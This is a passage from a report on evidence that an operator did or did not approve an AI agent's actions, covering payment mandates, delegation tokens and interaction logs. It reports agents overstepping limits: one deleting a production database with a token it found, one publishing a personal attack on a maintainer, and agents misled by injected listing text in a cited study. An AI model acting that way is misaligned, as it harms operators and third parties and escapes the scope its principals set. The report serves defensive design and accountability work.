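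It also does not settle who bears the loss. The documentation describes the mandates as supporting evidence that payment networks can use when they set their own liability rules. Under terms like Citi's, a bank could accept every signature as genuine and still refuse a refund.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard worked with Google to develop a related format called Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Fourez (2026) announced it on 5 March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Mastercard planned to build it into its own service for agent payments.

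Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the project's technical introduction, describes three layers of signatures:

| Layer | Who signs | What the layer contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, part of the card number and the public key of his device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
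| 3 | The agent | The final cart for the merchant and the final payment for the card network | About five minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one, so an investigator can trace a purchase from the agent's signature back to the user's device, and from there to the company that issued the user's card details. If the user confirms the final purchase himself, there is no third layer and his approval expires after about 15 minutes.

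When the agent buys something, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant. The introduction describes a product's name, brand, colour and size as only "informational context". If the user asks for a blue shirt and the agent buys a green one at the right price from the right shop, the payment can go through. The record would still help the user afterwards, because it would contain the word "blue" under his own signature. The format does not cover dispute resolution or key management.

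If an operator signs a 30-day permission on Monday and tells the agent in a chat on Tuesday to stop shopping, the signed permission remains valid. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and says that agents should give users a way to manage the mandates still in force.

Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that developed passkeys, which replace passwords. According to Kaushik, the group's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how the parties create and share a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how others can verify it. The companies hope common standards will keep payment networks from recording consent in incompatible ways.

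Both designs are still at an early stage. According to AP2's documentation, two FIDO working groups will continue to standardise it, and Mastercard labelled its specification a draft, version 0.1. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built one. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies were trying to make their protocols work together. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework is meant to let the companies in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

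### "Find a shirt under $30, but do not buy it"

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of what today's records lack. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

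AP2 can express some parts of this instruction better than others. It can easily express the price, using a constraint on the payment mandate that sets a maximum of 2,999 cents. The maximum applies to the whole payment, so a 28-dollar shirt with 5 dollars for delivery would exceed it, whether or not the user was thinking of delivery.

"A shirt" is harder to specify. AP2 matches products by an identifier, usually the shop's stock number, and the agent doesn't have those identifiers until it has searched. The user could sign a list of particular shirts after the search. He could also leave the products out, but then the mandate would permit other purchases, such as a 28-dollar toaster.

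AP2 has no constraint that means "do not buy". Each constraint limits a purchase that the agent may make, by merchant, item, amount, payment method, date or number of repeat purchases. A mandate for a shirt at up to $29.99 would therefore permit the purchase that the user wanted to forbid. The user should instead sign no mandate, or perhaps one with a maximum of zero.

The table compares two records the user might have. One is a mandate that the agent drafted by mistake and the user signed without noticing. It covers three listed shirts at two shops, for up to $29.99, and lasts an hour. The other sets a limit of zero.

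| What the agent buys | Mandate for a listed shirt up to $29.99 | Mandate with a limit of zero |
|---|---|---|
| A listed shirt for $28 | Supports the shop | Disproves approval |
| A listed shirt for $45 | Disproves approval | Disproves approval |
| Trousers for $28 | Disproves approval | Disproves approval |
| A listed shirt for $28, the next day | Disproves approval, because the permission has expired | Disproves approval only if the limit is still in force |
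| Two listed shirts in separate orders | Each order fits, but two receipts show that the agent bought twice | Disproves approval |

The first row is the purchase in Luitel's example. The mistaken mandate hurts the user here because it lets the shop produce his own signature on terms that the purchase meets exactly. Without the mandate, the shop would have no signed permission to show. The user's words "do not buy it" are not in the mandate, partly because AP2's designers wanted to keep users' conversations with their agents private, so he would have to get them from the agent's provider.

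The zero limit looks much better in the table, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. First, without a trusted timestamp, the user can't show that he signed it before the purchase. An agent that buys with a saved card or an old login never has to present it, so nobody else may have seen it before the dispute. Second, he could also have signed a more permissive mandate, and AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep a full list of what a key has signed.

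Not having signed a mandate helps the user show that he didn't approve the purchase only if the shop requires one. The AP2 specification requires merchants that follow it to receive a mandate before they complete a sale. If a shop sold the shirt without one, the user could point out that it has no signed approval. But most shops still accept orders from anyone who is logged in, so the missing mandate proves little about what he told his agent.

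Luitel proposes keeping the user's original words together with a structured version that the user approves, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase, no passing purchasing power to another agent". Every company's records would include the same random reference number for the task, and the shop would have to check the user's rules at checkout. AP2 could include a "no purchase" rule, because anyone may define new constraints and merchants must treat any constraint they do not recognise as failed. The AI AGENT Act in the US Senate would support some of this work by having the standards institute NIST identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records that link one company's part of the task to the next company's.

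### The intent gap

The mistaken shirt mandate is an example of the intent gap. Its signature and constraints are valid, but its instructions are the opposite of what the user wanted.

An operator says what he wants, the agent turns his words into constraints, the screen displays the constraints, and he confirms them with a signature. Any of these steps can introduce an error. AP2's documentation contains an error of this kind. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which in cents would be about a dollar. A program that made the reverse mistake would raise a user's limit a hundredfold, and the user would notice only if the approval screen showed the amount in dollars.

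The gap can also open after he signs, since an agent has to choose among products that all satisfy the constraints, and it chooses partly on the basis of what sellers write. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied this in September. They ran AP2's own sample software, version 0.2, with a dishonest merchant that put misleading text in its product listings. They measured three kinds of result:

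- In 90% of 50 trials, the agent looked up another user's payment details.
- In 56% of 50 trials, the signed cart differed from what the shop had displayed, for example in its price.
- In 73.3% of 90 trials, the agent chose a more expensive product because the listing contained a false claim about availability or about which product had replaced which.

The figures are high partly because the researchers used small Google models and refined the wording of the first two kinds between rounds. Those two kinds had started with success rates of 32% and 14%. But the third kind worked on all 17 Google models they tried, in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the more expensive product in 41.1% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%, so a model can learn to resist such claims. A protocol's designers can't assume that every agent will use such a model.

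Looking up another user's payment details is not a purchase, and the agent does it before there is any cart to approve. No mandate covers the lookup, so mandates can't help an operator whose agent did this.

The operator can find a difference between a cart and what the shop displayed, but only with a record of the display. Louck and colleagues propose that the agent save a copy of each listing when it appears and that software compare the signed cart with the copy. Their checks caught every type of forged cart they tested.

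The mandates do not show that an agent was misled into switching to a more expensive product. The cart contains a real product at its advertised price, and the proposed checks accepted all 68 carts of this type. The operator's messages to the agent would not show the deception either, because the misleading claim came from a web page. To show it, the operator would need a record of everything the agent read.

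Constraints would have stopped some of these purchases if anyone had set them. AP2's sample software includes two shopping agents. The one for users who are present creates both mandates with no constraints, and the software's tests confirm that an empty list of constraints produces no violations. The agent for absent users sets a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two constraints to carts produced by manipulated agents. The list of payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the payment, and a tight maximum blocked all 534 inflated prices. Both let through 597 carts with an extra product, because the total had not changed. The test did not include AP2's constraint on items, which should catch an extra product that has its own stock number.

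A narrow, specific mandate is far more useful to an operator than a general one. It blocks more purchases when shops check it, and if an unwanted purchase still goes through, that purchase is more likely to conflict with the mandate.

Aviv and colleagues similarly conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight as high in at least one type of system, and built demonstrations that covered all eight. They assumed that attackers could not forge signatures or swap one mandate for another. Even without those abilities, an attacker can change what the agent reads before anyone signs.

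### People who approve without reading

AP2's sample agent for users who are present can do without constraints only if the user checks the final cart carefully. People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. The signature looks the same whether the user studied the cart or approved it without reading it.

Louck and colleagues ran into this problem with their remedy for attacks that get the agent to buy a more expensive product. They suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases. They also tested it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It triggered a prompt for all 16 requests without a stated budget and for none of the eight with one. Someone who likes good shoes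 and never states a budget would see the prompt nearly every time he shopped, and it would nearly always be a false alarm.

The researchers acknowledge that the rule depends on the user reviewing the prompt. Their experiments involved no human subjects, so the 68 out of 68 result measures how often the warning appeared, not how often a person would have stopped the purchase.

Approval fatigue weakens an operator's case. Courts generally hold people to what they sign even if they didn't read it, so a careless tap counts as approval of an action he never thought about. His best protection is to sign tighter limits in advance and get fewer prompts, so that each prompt is more likely to matter. It might also help to record how long the approval screen was open. AP2's payment mandate has an optional field for risk signals from the trusted surface, and the field's contents are undefined, so a developer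 could put the time there. Two seconds on a screen with 40 lines of terms would suggest that he hadn't read them, although a shop could fairly answer that this was his own fault.

### Intent records for other actions

AP2's documentation says its general model could apply to actions besides payment. In that model, whoever controls the action, such as a website that publishes posts, asks the agent for a mandate, checks it and returns a signed receipt. Developers can define new types of mandate and constraints.

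Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, the documentation of an open-source project, offers a partial solution. Its intent mandate lists the tools an agent may use for a task and sets a spending cap and an optional expiry date. When the agent proposes a set of actions, the software refuses the whole set if any of them is not on the list. The software thus enforces the default of "do these things and nothing else".

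One way to handle publishing is to have the operator approve each post. The trusted surface would show him the finished post, he would sign its hash, and the website would reject any post without a matching signature. This would have been excellent evidence in the MJ Rathbun case, because the attack could have appeared only with a signature from the operator's key. But that operator wanted to read a blog rather than answer messages, so he probably wouldn't have agreed to sign every post.

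The alternative is an open mandate that lets the agent publish within limits. Some limits are easy for a program to check:

- The agent may post only on its own blog.
- It may publish at most one post a day.
- A post may have at most 800 words.
- It may not contain any name on a given list.
- The permission ends after 30 days.

The attack on Shambaugh could have satisfied all of these unless the operator had thought to put his name on the list. Even then, the agent could have avoided the name by writing about "a certain matplotlib maintainer".

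The operator needed a rule against personal attacks, and the line that prohibited being an asshole was more or less that rule, but AP2 could not enforce it. AP2 requires every new constraint to have an exact method, run by ordinary program code, for deciding whether an action satisfies it. No such program can reliably tell a personal attack from fair criticism. A language model might do it fairly well, but AP2 treats language models as potential attackers, and another model might disagree about a borderline post.

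Payments are much easier because a purchase can be described in a few fields, and the merchant and the payment company have a reason to check those fields because both have money at stake. A website that publishes blog posts has little reason to require a mandate, and an agent that runs its own website can publish without asking anyone.

Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, address parts of the problem. Anyone can submit a draft, so these are only proposals. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026) describes a tamper-evident record of how a piece of content passed through agents and filters. The record could show which program wrote a post and what changed on the way, but not whether the operator wanted it. Borthwick and Msebenzi's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), which shares its name with Mastercard's format, notes that existing constraints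 describe only the transaction and proposes adding conditions about the outside world, such as whether a market is open. For a blog post, a similar condition might be that the person it discusses has not asked the agent to stop.

IETF's *Intent Security* (2026) distinguishes two failures that need different evidence. The agent may break an existing constraint, or the record may lack a check that should have happened, such as a request for consent. If MJ Rathbun's operator had required his consent for any post about a named person, he could have pointed to the missing request. IETF contributors also expect agents to pass tasks to other agents, and the draft warns that constraints can weaken as each agent restates the task for the next.

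An open-ended task makes this harder because the operator delegates it partly to avoid deciding the details. A mandate for MJ Rathbun that listed every permitted repository, reply and subject would have taken hours to write and would have stopped the agent the first time it needed to do something unlisted. A mandate to "blog about your work" would have let the agent keep working, but it would also have covered the attack on Shambaugh, which was a blog post about the agent's work.

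## Delegation tokens that limit what the agent can do

Few websites ask an agent for a mandate, but most online services already require a token before they let a program change anything. An operator can use that check to limit an agent by having the service issue a delegation token that permits only what the task needs, instead of giving the agent his own password. The service then refuses everything else, whatever the agent has read or decided.

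The company that runs the service keeps the records of these checks, so the operator can't secretly change them. The records establish what the agent was able to do on that service, but they are weaker evidence of what the operator wanted.

### The fields of a token

Suppose an operator wants an agent to fix bugs in two code repositories, star-data and sky-plots, on the same hosting service. The agent may open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer accepts or rejects. It may not publish anywhere else, including on the operator's blog, which the same service hosts. A token for this job could have the following fields, with their usual technical names in brackets.

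| Field | Value in the example | What the field does |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The code host's authorisation server | Identifies whose signature to check |
| Subject (sub) | The operator's account | Identifies the person the agent acts for |
| Actor (act) | The agent's own identifier | Separates the agent's requests from the operator's |
| Audience (aud) | The code host's programming interface | Makes the token invalid at any other service |
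| Scope (scope or authorization_details) | Read code, propose changes and open pull requests, in star-data and sky-plots only | Sets the permitted actions and where the agent may take them |
| Expiry (exp) | 17:00 today, eight hours after issue | Ends the permission without anyone having to remember |
| Token ID (jti) | A unique string | Lets the issuer cancel this token and an investigator trace its use |
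| Key confirmation (cnf) | A hash of the agent's public key | Makes the token useless without the matching private key |

If the agent tries to post on the blog, the service finds that the blog's repository is not in the scope and refuses.

The actor field matters in a dispute because an operator who instead lends the agent his own login creates records that name him as the author of everything the agent does. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that shared logins undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. A shared login also leaves the operator unable to prove that he didn't take an action himself.

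The key confirmation field works through a standard called DPoP. With each request, the agent's software signs a short statement that includes the type of request, the web address and the time. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token. Someone who copies only the token can't produce that signature.

The operator can also revoke the token before it expires, but this may not take effect immediately, because many services check a token's signature and expiry without asking the issuer whether it has been revoked. If the operator revokes the example token at noon, such a service may accept it until it expires at 17:00. An operator who wants to show that he stopped the agent promptly should therefore record both when he revoked the token and when the service began refusing it.

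### How the operator grants it

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may use an account. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, describes OAuth as the main authorisation method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. A typical grant goes like this:

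1. The agent's software sends the operator's browser to the service's authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The operator logs in there, so the agent never sees his password, and the server shows him the list.
3. He approves it, and the server sends the agent's software a one-time code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It often gets a refresh token too, which it can use to obtain new access tokens without asking him again.
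5. The agent attaches the access token to each request, and the service checks it.

A refresh token can extend an eight-hour permission to months, so the expiry time on a single access token may make the grant look more limited than it was.

Traditional OAuth scopes are also coarse. The service defines a fixed set of short labels, and one label might permit writing to every repository the operator can access. If the service supports an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, the software can instead request a structured permission, such as one limited to pull requests in two named repositories.

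The authorisation server, not the operator, signs the token, so the evidence that he approved its scope is the server's record of his consent. The intent gap applies to a consent screen as much as to a mandate. The server also has a list of every token it has issued for his account, which the operator's own files lack. If the server keeps that list properly, he can use it to show that he gave the agent no second, broader token at that service. He would need the same list from every other service where the harm could have started.

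### Tokens that can only get narrower

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the parties in five layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools they call. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as it passes down the layers.

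In OAuth token exchange, the main agent gives its token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one for the sub-agent. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, OAuth handles one party acting for another but doesn't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to B and B calls on C. The record of who is acting, and with what permission, can become fragmented across the chain. Each exchange also requires a request to the authorisation server.

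Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting anyone. They use a keyed hash, H, which a program computes from a text together with a secret. The code host has a secret key, K, and builds the agent's token in two steps:

- s0 = H(K, token ID)
- s1 = H(s0, "pull requests in star-data or sky-plots, until 17:00")

The agent receives the token ID, the condition and s1. To give a sub-agent less, it adds a condition and computes one more value:

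- s2 = H(s1, "only star-data, until 12:10")

The sub-agent receives the ID, both conditions and s2, but not s1. The code host recomputes the chain from K and accepts the token only if the result is s2 and the request meets both conditions. To drop the last condition, the sub-agent would have to present s1, which nobody can compute from s2.

This is good protection but weak evidence, because the code host knows K and can compute a valid macaroon with any conditions. If the operator and the code host disagree about what he granted, a macaroon can't prove to a judge which of them is right.

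Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of conditions, and each block contains a new public key for verifying the next block's signature. The holder gets the matching private key, which lets them add another block but not remove one. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole token, and only the issuer could have signed the first block. However, the keys for later blocks are normally throwaway, so the token proves that somebody restricted it but doesn't identify who.

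A signed delegation chain fills that gap because each party signs with its own long-term key. In the example, the operator signs a statement that the agent's key may open pull requests in both repositories until 17:00. The agent then signs a statement that the sub-agent's key may open them in star-data until 12:10. The service checks that the key named in each link signed the next one, that each scope lies within the one before (S2 ⊆ S1), and that no link expires later than the one before. Mastercard's three layers of signatures, described earlier, form such a chain for purchases.

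These designs simplify the operator's case when there are many agents. No sub-agent can get more authority from the token than the operator put into it, so the operator can prove the limit of what the token authorized without collecting every message between agents.

### When the service refuses

If the agent tries to publish an attack on the blog and the code host refuses, there is no post, so probably nobody has a claim. The refusal may still be useful later because, like an AP2 merchant's error receipt, it leaves a dated outside record of what the agent attempted.

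The code host's record doesn't show that the operator opposed the attempt. It would look the same if he had told the agent to publish the post and forgotten that its token didn't cover the blog. Ruling that out would require the operator's messages to the agent.

Refusals also put the operator on notice. If the agent makes 40 attempts to reach the blog in a week, the operator will find it hard to argue that he could not have foreseen another attempt by a different route. An operator who collects records of refusals should therefore read them.

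### When the agent uses another credential

A token limits only the requests that carry it. When PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026, it used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, it was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

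The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the company created the token only to add and remove web domains. Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. Railway's API accepted the agent's deletion request as it would have accepted one from any script. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

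The two companies describe the available scopes differently. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, called every Railway token "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, and wrote that nobody could limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four levels:

- An account token reaches everything in the account.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace.
- A project token reaches one project, and the customer can confine it to one environment.
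- OAuth gives outside apps only the permissions that the user has granted.

PocketOS's token had account scope, the broadest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice of scope obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required.

Railway's list contradicts Crane on environments and resources. But much of his complaint about operations still holds, because the first three levels limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that PocketOS could have made a simple token that could change domains but not delete volumes. Confining the token to staging should still have protected the production data, unless the two environments shared the volume, which the agent later admitted it had not checked.

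Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, Information Age reports, "Didn't give it access, it found it". If that is right, PocketOS never approved the agent's use of the token, let alone the deletion. The token can't prove it, however. Railway's records would look the same if an employee had pasted the token into a chat and told the agent to use it. The operator would have to show how the agent got the token, with evidence such as:

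- the issuer's record of when somebody created the token, and with what scope
- the history of the file that contained it
- the agent's own log of searching for a credential and opening that file
- the configuration listing the credentials that the operator did give the agent
- the messages to the agent, in case one of them pointed to the file

Where the agent got the token affects the operator's liability as well as the question of approval. If the operator's own staff left it within reach, that would support a claim of negligence. If an attacker planted it, the operator can blame somebody else for at least part of the harm. If the agent took it from another company's system, that company may also bring a claim against the operator.

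DPoP would have stopped the agent only if the token's private key was stored where the agent couldn't reach it, such as in a security chip that signs only for approved programs. The agent could have found a key in a nearby file as easily as the token.

### When the harm is within the scope

Suppose the agent opens a pull request in star-data that fixes a real bug, but uses the description to attack the maintainer who rejected its last fix. The service accepts the request because the token is valid, the repository is on the list, and the scope permits opening pull requests. The maintainer can point to the consent record as evidence that the operator approved this kind of action.

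The operator would answer that he approved pull requests for fixing bugs, not for insulting people, but ordinary tokens have no field for purpose. In *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose. For each grant, their design keeps a separate record of the permitted purpose, the other parties, value limits, dates, conditions for revocation and whether the agent may delegate further.

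A dated statement of purpose, such as "fix bugs in astronomy software", would help the operator explain the scope he gave the agent. It wouldn't have stopped the insult, for the same reason that AP2 could not enforce a rule against personal attacks.

A delegation token is stronger evidence against the operator when its scope closely matches the harm. Opening a pull request requires writing some text, so permission to open one is weak evidence that the operator approved what the agent wrote. If an agent deletes a storage volume, permission to delete volumes is much stronger evidence against the operator, particularly if the service also offered a token without that permission. If the service offered only a token with full permissions, the operator's use of it reveals little about what he wanted.

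Quantity causes a similar problem. The example token would let the agent open 300 pull requests in an afternoon and overwhelm two volunteer maintainers, even though each request is permitted. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation are limits on such accumulated effects and enforcement at the moment an agent calls a tool.

ChainIT's payment credential works once, for one exact transaction. The agent acts alone within its limits, but a person must approve a hash of the transaction if it involves a new payee or a higher amount. As with signing every blog post, applying this to pull requests would let the operator prove that he had not approved the insult, but he would have to read everything first.

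### Why operators use broad tokens

According to NIST's blog post, broad credentials are appealing because a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. Many such keys can't be limited, and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Other people run the agent under their own account on their own computer, where it can do whatever they can.

Even when narrow tokens work properly, they can block actions that a job requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can be sure in advance what it will have to do. Suppose each job needs 12 permissions, and the operator has a 95% chance of foreseeing each one, independently of the rest. The operator will include all 12 in only 54% of jobs (0.95 to the power of 12), so the agent will be refused at least once in nearly half of them. These numbers are invented, but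 the chance of foreseeing every permission falls quickly as jobs require more of them.

When a token doesn't permit an action, the job fails or somebody has to approve more access, and NIST warns that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. An operator with 20 agents that each use five services also has 100 grants to set up, renew, review and cancel when the work changes. He therefore has a reason to prefer one token broad enough to permit everything the agents try to do.

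Refusing an agent access can also be dangerous, because the agent may look for another way in. PocketOS's agent went looking for a token after a credential problem, and NIST notes that even a strictly limited agent may search for forgotten credentials to gain more access. Narrowing the agent's own token while leaving a broad one on the same disk may give the agent a reason to look for the broad one, so the operator should remove old tokens first.

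Published evidence on excess access is mostly indirect, and the three findings below don't show what share of agents have more access than their tasks require. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* cites a 2025 survey in which machine identities outnumbered human ones by 80 to 1, and nearly half of them had sensitive or privileged access. That count covers machine accounts of every kind, and a privileged account may well need its privileges. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Bühler and others which found that MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, frequently run with broad access to the computer they are on. Information Age reports a survey by the security company Rubrik in which 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. That survey measured concern about agents, not the permissions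 they have.

### What NIST and the IETF have produced

NIST published its concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. In it, NIST proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. It also asks how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them, which is the right question for operators. The project will start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore not initially cover a hobbyist's agent that submits code to strangers, as MJ Rathbun did, though NIST may consider public-facing and individual agents later.

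The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. In a separate NIST consultation that spring, companies including Okta and Cloudflare largely wanted the same things: unique credentials for each agent, scoped authorisation and revocation at machine speed (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents*, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from access systems that are still maturing.

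In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They apply to tokens generally and, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), cover how to issue, verify and revoke them. A second blog post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. In mid-November the project was still collecting comments. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, but not yet the draft project description. The page had also renamed AI agents "SI agents", for super intelligence.

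Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft that NIST's post discusses, would carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people, agents and services, and help ensure that authority shrinks along the way. Another IETF draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, builds on OAuth so that a company's login system can help an agent get access to outside applications. Drake's *Agent Identity Registry* proposes a hierarchy of registries with an identity document for each agent. A registry could help an injured person find out which operator is behind an agent, but it would not reveal what the operator had approved.

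### What vendors sell

Companies can already buy much of this. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 products in November 2026, two of them with an open-source version. Since October, one of the 16, Aembit, has given employees' personal agents their own identities. Each identity is tied to the employee and has short-lived credentials that the company can revoke separately. Another product, from BeyondTrust, distinguishes an agent's actions from those of the person whose computer it uses.

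Larger vendors offer similar controls. According to IBM's product page *Agentic AI identity management*, when agents act through users' accounts, no reliable record separates what a person did from what an agent did on its own. IBM's remedy is to manage agents' identities and delegated permissions together and check them while the agent runs. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). The monitoring results could be valuable evidence if neither the agent nor the operator could alter them.

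Railway's MCP server offers an alternative to the kind of token that PocketOS left on disk. The customer logs in through a browser, chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and gets short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. The agent can call only a fixed set of tools through the server, but it can still misuse those tools. It can also bypass the server, as PocketOS's agent bypassed the dashboard, if it can find an old account token. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set means an agent can't "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

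## Interaction logs and how to make them trustworthy

Railway could see which token PocketOS's agent used to delete the production database, but only the messages to the agent, which are part of the interaction log, could show whether somebody had told it to use that token. An order would normally appear in the log, so that is the obvious place to look for evidence that the operator gave none. But the log usually consists of files on the operator's own computer, where the operator could alter them.

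### What the log has to contain

A chat transcript is not enough, because an operator can also steer an agent through its files and schedule. A log needs at least six kinds of entry to help settle whether the operator approved an action.

| Kind of entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The operator's messages, with sender, channel and time | An order would most likely appear here |
| Standing instructions and each change to them, with its author | A prohibition helps only if it was in force when the agent acted |
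| Scheduled tasks and each time they ran | An order from March can cause an action in June without a new message |
| Tool calls and their results | They establish what the agent did and what came of it |
| Approval prompts, with their exact wording, the answer and who gave it | A "yes" covers only what the prompt described |
| Web pages, emails and comments that the agent read | An instruction from a stranger is not the operator's |

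*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores much of this. Each entry has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules that software checked it against, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the agent's code, and the agent, if any, that delegated the task. No field is for the operator's own messages, so anyone who wanted to prove non-approval with this recorder would have to add one.

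An employee can approve an action that the firm's systems never authorised. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's chat window logged that an employee confirmed the email. The firm's authorisation server has to issue a permission for every such email, but it has no record of one for this email. The server's records therefore show that the email broke the firm's policy, but they don't prove that nobody approved it, because the employee may well have wanted to send it.

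### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* tested how much of this evidence a real agent leaves behind. The researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, had it carry out a series of tasks, and copied the disk after each one. By comparing successive copies they found out which files each task had created or changed:

- Session transcripts hold the conversation and each tool call with its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it.
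- Messages that arrive through Telegram carry the sender's name, account number and the time.
- Scheduled tasks leave both their definition and a history of each run, which helps to identify actions that no user message preceded.
- Old copies of the settings file survive as dated backups.
- Runtime logs list tool calls separately. A call that appears there but not in the transcript suggests that somebody edited the transcript. OpenClaw deletes these logs after 24 hours, so the comparison is possible only for a short time.

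The personality file has no history of its own, but the transcript records what the agent read from it or wrote to it with its tools. An investigator with MJ Rathbun's transcripts could have recovered some earlier versions of SOUL.md. If a combative line was already in the file when the agent opened it, and no earlier tool call had added it, the operator probably wrote it. An edit he made by hand would not appear in the transcript.

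A hasty reader can also misinterpret a transcript. When the main agent gives a sub-agent a task, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instruction as a message from the "user", although no human wrote it. With some models, OpenClaw also hides reasoning and tool calls from the operator's screen, so a plan in the transcript doesn't prove that the operator saw it.

The study proposes tracing each action back to its origin and putting it in one of four classes:

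- The user directly instructed it.
- The agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction.
- The agent started it by itself.
- The evidence does not settle where it came from.

These classes describe where an action came from, not whether the operator permitted it. An agent that finds and fixes a bug unprompted has started the action itself, but an operator who told it to look for bugs has approved the fix. Most disputes will probably be about ambiguous instructions, such as "Respond how you want". Even with a complete transcript, people could still disagree about what that instruction permitted.

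The researchers also found problems that the operator could not entirely solve by keeping better records. OpenClaw assembles the model's input from messages, memory and instruction files but does not store the result, so an investigator has to guess exactly what text the model received. The agent can also respond differently to the same request. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties. If the agent behaves well in a rerun, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would have needed an order to behave badly.

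### The agent's own reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and transcripts often include it. Reasoning such as "he rejected my code, so I will publish a post about him" is weaker evidence that the operator did not approve the action than it appears to be.

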